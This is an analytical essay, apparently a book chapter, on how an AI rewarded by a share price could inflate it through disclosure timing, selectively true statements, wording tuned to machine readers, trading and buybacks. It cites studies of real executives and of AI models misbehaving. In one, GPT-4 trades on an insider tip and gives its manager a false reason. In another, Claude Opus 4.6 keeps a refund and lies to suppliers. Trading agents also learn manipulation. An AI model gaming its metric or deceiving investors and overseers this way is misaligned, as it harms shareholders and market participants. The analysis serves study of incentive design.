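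Owners who distrust the share price could reward profit instead, but executives manipulate that too. *Bonus-Driven Repurchases*, which covers more than 1,000 companies over up to 15 years, reports no unusually good returns after buybacks at companies whose bonuses depended on earnings per share. This suggests that executives there bought shares to earn the bonus, not because the shares were cheap.

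### Evidence that share-based pay helps

Executives who own few shares can also waste shareholders' money. From 1974 to 1986, the average American chief executive's shares and options gained only about $3 for every $1,000 that shareholders gained. Bergstresser and Philippon cite Michael Jensen's estimate that excessive research and investment during the 1980s destroyed at least $10 billion at companies such as General Motors and Ford. An executive who wants to run a bigger company may build factories that never pay for themselves, and a stake in the share price gives her a reason to avoid such investments.

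Direct evidence that such a stake makes companies more valuable is mixed. Hamid Mehran found in 1995 that companies performed better when their managers held more of the shares and received more of their pay in equity. But good prospects may lead companies to pay in shares, and Darius Palia's 2001 results suggested that the link reflected underlying differences between companies. Caroline Flammer and Pratima Bansal came closer to an experiment by comparing companies where shareholder proposals to tie pay more to the long term narrowly passed with companies where they narrowly failed. The two groups should otherwise be much alike, and Flammer and Bansal found that passing a proposal improved long-run performance. This supports rewarding executives for later results, which could include later share prices, but is only weak evidence about the effects of rewarding them for next month's results.

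The economist Steven Kaplan has challenged the broader view that listed companies are too short-sighted. In *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2017), he points out that critics have made this complaint since around 1980. If they had been right, he argues, corporate profits should have suffered by then, but they were near record highs. Private investors should also have made exceptional returns by backing the long-term projects that listed companies neglected, and on the whole they hadn't. He also makes Jensen's point about the high share prices of loss-making start-ups.

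Kaplan's argument is strong evidence against a general collapse in investment but weaker evidence against modest distortions. A $1.8 million cut at the median company would be hard to detect in national profits, which also depend on taxes, wages and competition. Both findings can be true if most executives have a limited incentive to cut investment and partly act on it.

### Ralston Purina's $100 target

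In March 1986 the board of Ralston Purina, an American maker of pet food, promised 14 managers 491,000 shares if the share price closed at $100 or more for ten trading days in a row. The price was then $63.375, and the managers had ten years to reach the target. They reached it in February 1991, and the shares were worth $49.1 million. Campbell and Wasley showed in *Stock-based incentive contracts and managerial performance* (1999) that the target had been far too easy.

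A rise from $63.375 to $100 over ten years is only 4.67% a year. Dividends of about 3.1% would have brought shareholders' return to 7.77%, compared with the 7.5% that ten-year government bonds paid with no risk. Campbell and Wasley estimated that investors required 14.7% a year from Ralston's shares. With dividends supplying 3.1%, the price would have had to grow by 11.6% a year, to about $190 by the end of the contract. The managers could have collected their full award while leaving shareholders $90 a share worse off than they had reason to expect.

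Ralston's share price took four years and eleven months to reach the target. Growth of 11.6% a year would have brought it to about $109 by then. Shareholders gained $3.1 billion, but they would have gained $2.1 billion more if Ralston had kept up with its industry. Eleven of thirteen comparable companies would have met an equivalent target sooner, in two and a half years on average.

Requiring ten closes in a row protected the owners against a brief jump in the price, but the managers could still be rewarded for a rising market rather than their own work. The target also ignored dividends, so the managers had a reason to keep them low. Ralston's dividend yield fell from 3.1% to 1.8%, below the industry's 2.4%, while the company spent $1.8 billion on buybacks, which return cash without lowering the share price the way dividends do. However, the contract weakened the incentive to keep dividends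 low by crediting the managers with dividends on their promised shares.

Ralston's managers reached the $100 share price without cutting research, which rose from 0.8% to 1.0% of sales, or advertising, which rose from 9.1% to 12.0%. Campbell and Wasley think the managers mostly carried on as before, because that was enough to reach the target, and avoided anything that might put the award at risk. The company-specific part of the shares' daily volatility fell by a third. An all-or-nothing target encourages this caution when success is likely, but it would encourage gambling when success is unlikely.

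General Dynamics, a defence contractor, had better results with a different design in 1991. It paid executives a cash bonus for each $10 rise in the share price that lasted ten trading days, and the first bonus required growth of 11.87% a year. Its managers shrank the company as military spending fell, which created value for shareholders. But General Dynamics badly needed a new strategy and Ralston didn't, so the contracts can't explain the whole difference in results.

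### Tesla's market-value targets

Tesla's 2025 award to its chief executive, Elon Musk, combines market value with measures of the business itself. *Tesla shareholders approve $1 trillion pay package for Elon Musk* (Jacobs, 2025) reports that about 75% of the voting shares supported the award in November 2025, when Tesla was worth $1.54 trillion. The first of the award's twelve parts requires a market value of $2 trillion, the next nine each require another $500 billion, and the last two each require another $1 trillion, for a final target of $8.5 trillion.

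Judged by market value alone, the first step is easier than Ralston's. Growing from $1.54 trillion to $2 trillion over ten years takes about 2.6% a year, while reaching $8.5 trillion takes about 18.6%. But Musk must also meet operating goals to receive each part of the award, Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, said, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr's *Νέο πρόγραμμα αμοιβών για τον Μασκ προτείνει η Tesla*. These goals include delivering 20 million vehicles and a million robots, putting a million robotaxis into service, and having 10 million active subscriptions to Tesla's driving software. The profit goals start at $50 billion a year, about three times the rate Tesla was earning in the third quarter of 2025.

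The operating goals guard against rewarding a bubble, since investors' enthusiasm alone can't meet them. The market-value goal gives some protection against selling a million robots at a ruinous loss. But each operating goal is also a proxy. Tesla's filing doesn't make clear whether free trials count as subscriptions, so giving the software away might help to meet that goal. The profit measure leaves out depreciation, the yearly cost of wear on factories and machines, so it makes a company that spends heavily on them look more profitable.

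A market value target also creates different incentives from a share price target. Ralston's managers could return cash through buybacks without making their $100 share price target harder to reach. But buybacks reduce market value, as dividends do, so Tesla's award gives a reason to keep the cash. Issuing new shares to buy another company raises market value even if existing owners gain nothing, so an AI with the same award would have reason to check whether the contract adjusts for it.

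Tesla's accounts for 2025 valued Musk's pay at $158 billion, but he received nothing. The Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk’s Tesla compensation totals $158 billion for 2025* (2026) reported that Tesla had met none of the main award's market-value or operating targets, and EconoTimes' *Tesla Puts CEO Elon Musk's 2025 Stock Awards at $158.36 Billion* (2026) reported in October 2026 that none of his shares had unlocked in 2025. The total also included a separate interim award of $26 billion, which Musk forfeited in April 2026 after his 2018 pay package was reinstated. Peterson's *Elon Musk’s Tesla Compensation Last Year Surpassed $158 Billion* (2026) put Tesla's value at $1.2 trillion at the start of May 2026, less than when shareholders voted on the award and $800 billion short of its first market-value target.

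## Moving the price through disclosure

Most of those executives raised the share price by changing something the company did, such as cutting research. Changing what investors hear is often easier. The pump maker's AI writes the company's announcements, decides when to publish them, and has far more information about the company than their readers do. It could lie, but auditors check the accounts and the law punishes false statements. It can also raise the price considerably by choosing which true things to say.

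### Why silence can be bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that a seller can't gain by hiding bad news from sceptical buyers. Suppose the AI knows whether the pump maker is worth $10, $15, $20, $25 or $30 a share, and investors think the five values equally likely. The AI can prove the true value at no cost or say nothing. It can't make a false claim, because investors would check it.

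If investors learned nothing from a company's silence, they would pay the average, $20, for its shares. An AI whose company was worth $25 or $30 would then do better by proving it. Investors can work this out, so they conclude that a silent company is worth at most $20, and they pay $15, the average of the three remaining values. But then an AI whose company is worth $20 gains by proving it. That leaves $10 and $15, with an average of $12.50, so the AI with the $15 company proves its value too. In the end, only the $10 company stays silent, and investors pay $10 for its shares.

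Economists call this unravelling. If it worked perfectly, the owners could score the AI on the share price without worrying about what the AI left out. For that to happen, investors have to be able to check every claim, which rules out most statements about the future. Disclosure also has to be free, and investors have to know that the AI has something to disclose.

### When silence pays

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling can stop early when disclosure is costly. The pump maker might have to reveal its designs to prove how good they are, and rivals would copy them. If this costs $3 a share, an AI whose company is worth $15 would get a price of $12 by proving the value and $12.50 by staying silent along with the $10 company. So it stays silent, and unravelling stops there. If every value from $10 to $30 were equally likely, all companies worth less than 10 + 2c dollars would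 stay silent, where c is the cost of disclosure. With a cost of $3, every company worth less than $16 would stay silent.

With costs of this kind, the AI still can't fool investors on average, since they pay $12.50 for companies worth $12.50 on average. But a $10 company and a $15 company now have the same price, so the AI gains nothing by making small improvements to a bad company.

Ronald Dye's 1985 model is more worrying for the pump maker's owners. In it, investors don't know whether the company has any information to disclose. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the AI hasn't yet run the tests that would reveal the company's value. A silent AI may be hiding bad results or may have no results, and in the second case the company is worth $20 on average. Investors therefore pay

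(0.5 × 20 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 15) / (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1) = $17.86

for a silent company. The AI with the $20 company still discloses, but the AIs with the $10 and $15 companies don't. The worst company sells for $7.86 more than it is worth, and honest companies that really have no results sell for $2.14 less than their average value. If the chance of having no results falls to 10%, the price of silence falls to $13.57, and only the $10 company hides.

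So an AI rewarded by the share price has a reason to keep investors uncertain about what it knows. It could run the field tests without announcing them and publish the results only if the pump passed. Investors might respond by assuming that a capable AI has already tested everything, and they would then be much less willing to excuse its silence. The owners could help by publishing a list of planned tests before the AI runs them.

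Human managers sometimes seem to hide bad news. The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), a proposal to let American companies report less often, cites research suggesting that career worries and some pay arrangements encourage this, particularly when managers face little risk of a lawsuit.

### Misleading people with true statements

Suppose the pump maker has had a mediocre quarter. Sales were $95 million, down from $100 million a year earlier but up from $90 million in the previous quarter. Profit fell from $10 million to $8 million over the year, orders rose by 12%, and a new pump failed its field test.

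The AI can move the share price without making a false statement. It can compare sales with the previous quarter and report growth of almost 6%, even if pump sales always rise at this time of year. It can put the orders in the headline and the fall in profit on page nine. If it expects a profit of $8 million, it can forecast $7 million and later announce that the company beat its forecast by 14%. It can also publish the news about the failed pump the day after the owners record its score.

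The share price should fall when the AI issues a low forecast. The trick still works if investors reward the company more for beating the forecast than they punished it for the low forecast. It also works if the owners measure the AI's gain from the price just after the forecast.

Companies can also hide things by saying too much. In an October interview for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *What Trump's sheriff of Wall Street said in his address* (2026), SEC chair Paul Atkins called 80 pages of risk warnings "crazy" and argued that excessive disclosure can obscure what matters. He wanted shorter reports, but those also give companies more choice about what to leave out.

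Some evidence suggests that investors miss bad news that companies have disclosed. The SEC describes a 2025 study by Raluca Chiorean and colleagues of companies that significantly changed the wording of their quarterly reports. These companies' shares did worse around the filing date and over the following quarter. If investors had understood the changes at once, the shares shouldn't have continued to do worse after the filing.

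The best evidence on timing comes from chief executives whose shares were about to vest. *Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months* (Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto and colleagues, 2018) found that they released 20% more discretionary news, which a company can choose whether and when to announce, in the months when their shares vested. The increase was entirely in positive news, and there was no increase in news that companies had to release. The share price rose temporarily, and the chief executives sold shortly afterwards.

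Boards had set the vesting dates several years earlier, so they probably did not choose them to coincide with good news. Companies also released less news in the months before and after, which suggests that executives were moving announcements into the vesting months. The size of the increase in news is less certain, since a 2014 working paper by Edmans and colleagues put it at 5% over the previous month.

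The news in these results could all have been true, but the people who bought the chief executives' shares paid a price that soon fell back. Investors could have worked out the vesting months in advance, as the researchers did, and treated good news in those months with more suspicion. The temporary price rises suggest that they were not suspicious enough. An AI scored on 31 December would have the same reason to save good news for December, and it could plan the whole year's announcements around that date.

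### Writing for machines

Many readers of company reports are now programs. Automated downloads of American companies' annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Investment firms use such programs to turn a report into numbers, including a score for how positive it sounds.

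A simple program scores a document's tone by counting the words that appear on a list of negative terms. In 2011 Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list for financial documents, because ordinary lists treated many neutral accounting words as negative. Once the list was public, any company could see which words would lower its score. If "declined" is on a program's list and "below" isn't, the pump maker's AI can write that sales "came in below last year's" instead of "declined", and a human reader will learn the same thing.

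*How to Talk When a Machine is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether companies do this. It estimated how many machine readers a company had from automated downloads of its filings and from how many of its shares were held by investors equipped with AI. After 2011, companies with many machine readers reduced their use of words that the new list counted as negative more than companies with few did. Comparing the change in the two groups helps to rule out causes that made all companies more positive, such as the recovery from the financial crisis.

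The pattern appeared again after 2018, when Google released BERT, a language model that judges words in context. The effect was stronger at companies that needed to raise outside money and at those with less to fear from lawsuits, where a better score would be more valuable or less risky to seek. Speech-analysis software also rated executives at companies with many machine readers as sounding more positive and excited.

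These results show that companies adapt to their readers, but they are weaker evidence that the readers were fooled. Companies may have to keep adapting their wording even if investment firms allow for it, as in Stein's model of signal jamming. Changing a few words probably does less direct damage than neglecting customers to inflate earnings.

An AI could do this far more thoroughly than a human press office. Suppose it writes a thousand equally accurate drafts of the annual report, scores each with the kind of program investors use, and publishes the best. If the scores follow a bell curve, the published draft will on average score about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, even though nothing about the company has changed. Better programs should reduce this gain because their scores would depend less on wording, and they are also much less likely than a tired analyst to miss a warning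 in the report.

### A trading agent that learned to post

An AI that trades shares can also publish text about them. In a pump-and-dump scheme, someone who owns shares talks up the price and then sells. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, used a simulated market to test whether a learning agent would discover a similar scheme on its own.

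The market replayed real Nasdaq orders for eight companies and one index fund. About every 30 seconds, the trading agent chose two numbers. The first set how many shares to buy or sell. The second, between −1 and 1, set the mood of a social media post, from extremely negative to extremely positive. Llama 3.2, a small language model from Meta, wrote the post. The agent's reward was the percentage change in its portfolio's value. Byrd never told the agent to mislead anyone, and it had no information about what either number meant.

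A second agent read the posts and traded on them about once a minute. It used another language model to label each post positive, neutral or negative, with a confidence between 0 and 1, then added up the confidence for each label and acted on the label with the largest total. A small change can therefore reverse its decision. If it has seen one positive post at 0.9 and two negative ones at 0.6 and 0.5, the negative total is 1.1 and it sells. Another positive post at 0.3 raises the positive total to 1.2, and it buys.

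Byrd ran the two agents together 180 times with the trading agent unable to post and 180 times with it able to post. Posting raised the trading agent's average profit by 50%, from about $533 to about $803 per hour of trading, and profits rose for seven of the nine shares. The reader's average loss grew by 14%. Byrd concludes that the trading agent learned to influence the reader's trades for its own benefit.

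The result is suggestive but not conclusive. Profits varied enormously from run to run, and Byrd does not report a significance test. A rough calculation from the published figures, treating the runs as independent, suggests that chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in six. The reader lost only about $2.50 more an hour, so very little of the trading agent's extra $270 can have come directly from the reader. The rest would have to come from luck or from the replayed orders, whose owners had placed them long before and couldn't react.

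Byrd also measured the effect of posting using only the hour of data that the agent had trained on. When the agent traded alone, it made more than $500 on average in that hour, but only about $20 in a later half-hour it hadn't seen. The reader also couldn't learn to ignore the posts. Byrd suggests using a reader that can, which would show how much manipulation it takes before the reader starts to ignore them.

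The trading agent picked a number, and the language model wrote posts to match it. One post described 10,000 shares "being unloaded in a matter of minutes", which hadn't happened, and accused other traders of running a pump-and-dump. This division of labour is interesting even if the profit turns out to be luck, because someone who inspected either part alone might find no plan to deceive anyone.

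### The Citrini memo

A fictional market report may have helped to move the stock market in February 2026. On Sunday 22 February, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", which is written as if in June 2028. In it, AI agents replace huge numbers of office workers, spending collapses, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls by 38%. Citrini labelled it a "scenario, not a prediction", according to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*.

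The S&P 500 fell by 1% on the Monday. American Express and the delivery company DoorDash, both named in the memo, fell by 7.2% and 6.6%, according to The Daily Upside's *Hypothetical AI Doomsday Scenario Lights Up Wall Street's HALO Trade* (2026). Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the market's dip that week may have been the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

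The evidence supports little more than the claim that the memo partly caused Monday's fall. Investors were also worried about new American tariffs. On the same day, Anthropic announced a tool for updating programs written in COBOL, an old language that many banks still use, and shares in IBM, which sells the computers that run them, fell by 13%. Investors had also panicked about AI before the memo. *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 fell by 1.6% on 12 February, when investors sold shares in companies that looked likely to lose out to AI. And although the memo had circulated since Sunday, the index opened roughly flat on Monday and briefly rose, according to *Mr. Market's Malign Mood* by the market strategist Sosnick (2026).

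The strongest evidence that the memo influenced share prices is that losses were concentrated in the sectors it described, as Semafor's *Viral AI thought experiment drives tech sell-off* (2026) reported. Neither tariffs nor a COBOL tool seems an obvious reason for DoorDash to lose 6.6% in a day. The memo probably explains a good part of the falls in the companies it named and a smaller part of the fall in the index, but one day's prices aren't enough to measure either effect.

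The memo contained no secret information about any company, and nobody could have checked its claims in 2026. Unravelling doesn't protect investors against this kind of text. The pump maker's AI could likewise publish a vivid story about a future drought in which irrigation pumps are extremely valuable, label it as fiction, and hope it pushes the share price up. Most such stories would probably fail, since people constantly publish gloomy and hopeful scenarios and almost none of them move the market, but an AI can write a great many of them cheaply.

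### Deceiving a manager, a customer or a market

Language models have already misled people while trying to make money in simulations. In a 2023 test, the safety organisation Apollo Research had OpenAI's GPT-4 act as a share trader for a struggling firm. *AI Decides to Engage in Insider Trading* (Schneier, 2023) describes how the experimenters put the model under pressure: its manager demanded better results, its search for safer trades failed, and a colleague predicted a falling market. Another employee then gave the model a secret tip and made clear that management would not approve of trading on it. Apollo Research found that the model often made the trade and then gave its manager a different reason for it.

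Models newer than GPT-4 have shown related behaviour. In Vending-Bench, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, a model runs a vending-machine business for a year with instructions to make as much money as it can. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had promised a customer a refund and then kept the money, and had lied to suppliers to get lower prices. It earned more than any model Andon Labs had tested before.

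Vending-Bench provides some evidence that a capable model will deceive people for profit when its instructions push it that way, but very little evidence about whether a model could deceive a market. The AI dealt directly with the vending-machine customer and suppliers. To keep a $3.50 refund, it had to fool only one customer, who would notice sooner or later that the money hadn't arrived. Raising a share price would require persuading enough investors to trade, despite professionals who make money by finding out that the AI is wrong. The victims would also be harder to identify, because someone who overpaid for a share may never learn why.

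In the insider-trading test, GPT-4 misled its own manager, which makes the test closer to the pump maker's problem in one respect. The pump maker's owners also rely on their AI to explain its actions. If it hides its reasons from them, they can't tell whether better pumps or better announcements raised the price.

### Fewer compulsory reports

Compulsory reports limit all these tactics because they force companies to publish certain figures at certain times, whether the news is good or bad. American companies have had to report quarterly since 1970. Each year they file three quarterly reports, which an independent accountant reviews, and an audited annual report.

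In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting public companies replace their three quarterly reports with a single half-yearly one. The rule hasn't changed yet. In October an SEC spokesperson told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the agency had nothing to share on timing. *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), published by the law firm A&O Shearman on 23 November, still describes the change as a proposal and says that final rules from the SEC's agenda are expected in early 2027.

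Suppose the pump maker switches to half-yearly reports and its owners score the AI on 31 July. The latest reviewed accounts would describe the company in December. Under the present rules, investors would also have figures for March. In its analysis, the SEC accepts that less frequent reports may let prices stray from fundamental value for longer and then jump further when the figures are published. The SEC also warns that bad management decisions could grow into bigger problems before investors can react.

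Supporters reply that quarterly reporting is expensive and makes managers short-sighted, as McGee, Gillison and Sen explain in *SEC proposes allowing public companies to opt out of quarterly earnings reports*. The SEC estimates that switching to half-yearly reports would save a company $198,000 a year in direct costs. It also cites a survey of 400 executives, in which 78% said they would give up at least a little long-term value to make earnings look smoother. An AI scored on the share price might face less of this pressure if results came out twice a year instead of four times.

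The evidence on whether frequent reporting makes companies short-sighted is mixed. American companies that moved to more frequent reporting between 1950 and 1970 cut investment substantially, but studies in the United Kingdom and Singapore found that quarterly reporting had little effect on investment. A group of Wharton professors has argued that the proposal overstates the benefits of half-yearly reports and understates the harms, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026).

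Many companies might keep publishing quarterly results because their investors demand them, according to experts in Rice Business' *10q rarely breaks earnings news so why keep it*. Larger American companies already issue a voluntary earnings release alongside 92% of their quarterly reports, while smaller ones do so for 56%. When Austria dropped its quarterly requirement for leading listed companies, few stopped reporting quarterly, but most left out the explanatory notes. Earnings releases can also be more optimistic than the official filings for the same quarter. If the pump maker switched to half-yearly reports, its AI could keep publishing quarterly updates and decide each time which figures to include.

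## Moving the price through trading

The pump maker's AI can raise the share price without telling investors anything. It controls the company's cash and can use it to buy the company's own shares, and a large enough purchase raises the price by itself. An AI that manages a fund can raise a share price the same way with its clients' money.

### Price impact

Price impact is the change in price that a trade causes. Part of it is mechanical. Suppose investors are offering 500 of the pump maker's shares at $20.00, another 500 at $20.05 and 1,000 at $20.10. Someone who wants 1,500 shares at once has to take the first two offers and half of the third, so the latest price becomes $20.10. The mechanical part usually fades as new sellers arrive.

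The rest of the price rise can last, because other traders don't know why the buyer was in a hurry. She may have heard about a large order for pumps, so they raise their estimates of what a share is worth. An AI that has no news can benefit in the same way, because other traders may suspect that it does.

Larger trades move the price more, but not in proportion to their size. *The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) cites a large body of evidence that price impact grows with the square root of the amount traded. Under this rule, a trade four times as large moves the price only twice as far.

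### Buying slowly and selling fast

A trader may be able to profit from this pattern. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) models a trader who buys v shares in each period, with v negative for a sale. The trade moves the market price by f(v). The trader deals at the previous price plus κv, where κ is the extra cost of trading more at once. Prices also move at random, but those movements average zero and can be left out here.

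Let κ be 0.5 and the starting price be 100. The trader buys one share in each of four periods, then sells two in each of the next two. The table compares a market where f(v) = v with one where buying v shares raises the price by √v and selling v shares lowers it by the same amount.

| Period | Trade | Cash if f(v) = v | Price after | Cash if square root | Price after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buy 1 | −100.50 | 101 | −100.50 | 101 |
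| 2 | Buy 1 | −101.50 | 102 | −101.50 | 102 |
| 3 | Buy 1 | −102.50 | 103 | −102.50 | 103 |
| 4 | Buy 1 | −103.50 | 104 | −103.50 | 104 |
| 5 | Sell 2 | +206.00 | 102 | +206.00 | 102.59 |
| 6 | Sell 2 | +202.00 | 100 | +203.17 | 101.17 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | | +1.17 | |

In both markets the purchases push the price up by 4. In the square-root market each sale of two shares pushes it down by only 1.41, so the last two shares sell for more than in the other market. The trader ends with no shares and a profit of about 1.17.

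Gur Huberman and Werner Stanzl gave the standard definition of such a scheme in 2004. A dynamic arbitrage is a series of trades v₁, v₂, …, v_T for which

v₁ + v₂ + … + v_T = 0 and E[X_T] > 0

where X_T is the trader's cash at the end, having started with none. The first condition makes it a round trip. The second requires a profit on average, so a single attempt may still lose money. Huberman and Stanzl showed that if a trade's lasting impact depends only on its size, it must be proportional to size to rule these schemes out.

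In the f(v) = v market, the expected profit on any round trip is (0.5 − κ) times the sum of the squared trades. When κ is 0.5, the expected profit is zero regardless of the order or size of the trades, and when κ is higher, every round trip loses money on average. Higher costs give less protection in the square-root market. If κ rises to 0.6, the round trip in the table loses 0.03, but the same pattern with half as many shares earns about 0.74.

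### Whether a learning agent finds the round trip

Real traders don't have the formula for price impact, so Tsaknaki and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn a profitable round trip by trial and error in a simulated market. The simulation lasted 21 periods. Price impact grew much more slowly with trade size than a square root would, so buying ten shares moved the price only 26% further than buying one. The agent could see the time, the price and its own holding. It trained on 500 simulated episodes and had to end each with no shares.

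The competing method had a large advantage, because it knew the correct formula and only had to estimate the three numbers in it. It did so from either 500 or 5,000 simulated orders and then calculated the best round trip. The researchers tested each method on 1,000 new simulations, and repeated the whole procedure 100 times for the model-based method. These are the average profits, in ten-thousandths of a unit of price:

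| Volatility | Learning agent (500 episodes) | Model-based (500 orders) | Model-based (5,000 orders) | Best plan found with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | −1,071 | 13 | 23 |
| Medium | 5 | −2,562 | 1 | 25 |
| High | 11 | −5,942 | −4,082 | 48 |

At low volatility the model-based method beat the agent, but only when it had ten times as much data. At medium volatility the agent did better than the model-based method with either amount of data. The model-based profit of 1 was statistically significant in 5 of the 100 repeats, about what chance would produce. At high volatility the agent's profit of 11 could easily have been luck, and the model-based method lost heavily because noise ruined its estimates.

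The high figure is also the realistic one, because Tsaknaki and colleagues derived it from Microsoft's share price in April 2018. So no method made a reliable profit under the conditions closest to a real market.

The experiment's design also left the agent less to discover. As the paper prints the reward, each step adds the value of the shares bought instead of subtracting it, which encourages buying. With that sign reversed, the agent learned to sell first. This market rewards many small trades followed by a large one in the other direction, and the rule that the agent must finish with no shares forced the large trade at the end. The experiment shows that a simple agent can learn a manipulative strategy from little data, in a market that researchers designed to contain one.

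### When the agent doesn't need a trading profit

A market without dynamic arbitrage protects investors from people who manipulate prices to profit from the trades themselves. An AI scored on the price can still raise its score by manipulating the price, even if it loses money on the trades.

Take the f(v) = v market with κ at 0.5, where no round trip makes money. Suppose the AI also has a stake that pays it H dollars for every dollar the price rises. If it buys n shares one at a time, it raises the price by n dollars and pays n²/2 dollars more than the shares would have cost at the starting price. Counting that whole amount as a loss, its net gain is

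Hn − n²/2

which is greatest when n equals H. If H is 10, the AI buys ten shares, loses $50 on them and collects $100. If the price then stays up until it has sold the shares again, it recovers the $50 too. An AI whose final goal is the price would not count the $50 as a cost in the first place, and would go on buying until its cash ran out.

Stakes like this are common in finance, where many contracts pay out according to a benchmark, a published figure that summarises prices or interest rates. Zhang (2019) observes that the volume of contracts settled on a benchmark is often much larger than the volume of trades used to calculate it, so a trader with a large contract can gain by moving the benchmark with fairly small trades. Duffie and Dworczak (2014), in *Robust Benchmark Design*, treat this incentive as the central difficulty in designing a benchmark, because the data come from people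 whose profits depend on the result.

A fund has an outside stake in every share it already owns. Suppose an AI manages a fund with a million shares of a small company, last traded at $20. Just before the close on the day the fund reports its value, the AI buys 10,000 more and pushes the price up by 20 cents. It overpays by at most $2,000, but the fund's reported value rises by about $200,000. Human managers seem to do this too. In 2002 Mark Carhart and colleagues reported evidence that American fund managers inflated their quarter-end results with last-minute purchases of shares they already held.

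*An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, 2019) simulates a trader with a stake in a benchmark to see who loses money from the manipulation. Ten ordinary traders and one manipulator traded a single asset, and the benchmark was the average price of all trades, weighted by volume. The manipulator's stake was worth 40 units of the benchmark, four times the largest position anyone could hold in the market. The asset was worth about 100,000 on average, and the manipulator could shift the prices it offered by one of five amounts, from 0 to 5,000. The researchers looked for combinations of strategies in which no trader would gain by switching, and ran each combination at least 50,000 times.

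The manipulator chose a shift of 2,500 in all six versions of the market. It lost money on its trades but gained more than that through the benchmark. The ordinary traders did better than they would have without manipulation, because the manipulator kept offering them good prices. People outside the market who held the other side of the benchmark contracts bore the losses.

This matters for enforcement because the people best placed to notice the odd trades have no reason to complain. Shareholders who sell to the pump maker's AI at an inflated price have no reason to complain either.

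The manipulator in this simulation followed rules that Shearer and colleagues wrote, so the simulation shows how manipulation affects a market but not whether an AI would discover the strategy. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) added strategies learned through deep reinforcement learning, and again found that the manipulator lost on its trades and gained on the benchmark. Both studies use one simple benchmark and ordinary traders who follow very basic rules.

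### Buying back shares before the score is taken

The pump maker's AI has an outside stake in the share price and can have the company buy large amounts of its own shares. Suppose the AI's owners will record its score at the close on 31 December. About a million of the company's shares trade each day, and the AI has the company buy 250,000 a day for the 20 trading days before that date, for a total of 5 million shares, or 5% of the company.

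A common rule of thumb estimates price impact as the share's daily volatility times the square root of the amount bought divided by daily volume. If volatility is 2% a day and the company buys five times the daily volume, the estimate is 2% × √5, or about 4.5%. That raises a $20 share to about $20.89, and the AI's score rises by the same 89 cents. The company pays an average of roughly $20.60 a share. If each share was really worth $20, it overpays by about $3 million in total, which costs the remaining owners 3 cents a share.

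A trader who pushes up a share price by buying pushes it back down when selling. An AI that has the company buy its own shares avoids this, because the company can cancel the shares and never has to sell them.

The same purchases can benefit the owners. If the shares were worth $20 but traded at $16, and the company paid an average of $16.50, each remaining share would gain about 18 cents. An outsider who saw only the trades could not tell the two cases apart. The AI might know which case it was in, but a score based on the price would give it a reason to buy in either case.

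American law lets companies buy their own shares and offers them a safe harbour, a set of conditions that protects them from some accusations of manipulation. The SEC adopted it in 1982 as Rule 10b-18. On any given day, the company must:

- buy through a single broker or dealer, with some exceptions
- avoid making the day's opening trade, and stop buying ten minutes before the close, or thirty minutes if the shares trade less actively
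- pay no more than the highest independent bid or the last independent sale price, whichever is higher
- buy no more than 25% of the average daily volume over the previous four weeks, apart from an allowance for one large block a week

A company that meets all four conditions does not count as a manipulator merely because of the manner, timing, price and volume of its purchases. If it fails to meet one, it loses the protection for that day, but it hasn't necessarily broken the law.

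The AI plans to buy 250,000 shares a day, the most the volume limit allows. The timing condition rules out a burst of buying in the final minutes of 31 December. The price condition should make the real impact smaller than the rule-of-thumb estimate, because the company can pay a higher price only after the market has reached it. Neither condition prevents a month of steady buying that ends on the day the score is taken.

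The safe harbour doesn't protect a company that buys back shares while hiding important news, or one whose purchases meet the conditions but form part of a scheme to evade securities law. Whether an AI can have a scheme in the legal sense is a separate question. The conditions also don't prevent a legal buyback that wastes the owners' money.

The results of Dittmann and colleagues suggest that human executives don't time buybacks to suit their vesting dates, which is somewhat reassuring. But those executives had boards, lawyers and reputations to consider, and few had pay that depended entirely on one day's closing price.

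### Traders that learned to inflate a price

Traders can manipulate prices by spoofing, which means placing orders and cancelling them before they go through, so that others see demand that isn't there. Tsaknaki and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment whose designers gave a learning agent manipulative tactics of this kind, and the agent learned when they worked. Jiang's *When AI Follows the Rules but Misses the Point* mentions simulations in which agents arrived at something like spoofing because placing and quickly cancelling orders moved prices in their favour.

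In *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (2020), Takanobu Mizuta, who works at a Japanese investment firm, gave a trading agent no tactics. He built a market of 900 simulated traders, each guided by some mixture of the asset's fundamental value, recent price movements and chance. The agent was a list of 800 actions, each to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. A genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection, started with 10,000 random lists. It ran each list through the market, kept the 400 that earned the most, and produced new lists mostly by combining and randomly altering those. It repeated this for 1,500 generations, or 15 million runs of the market.

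Under the winning list, the agent bought heavily at first and pushed the price up. Trend-following traders then kept the price rising, although the agent was buying much less. The agent later sold its shares to them for more than it had paid, though nothing in its design referred to manipulation.

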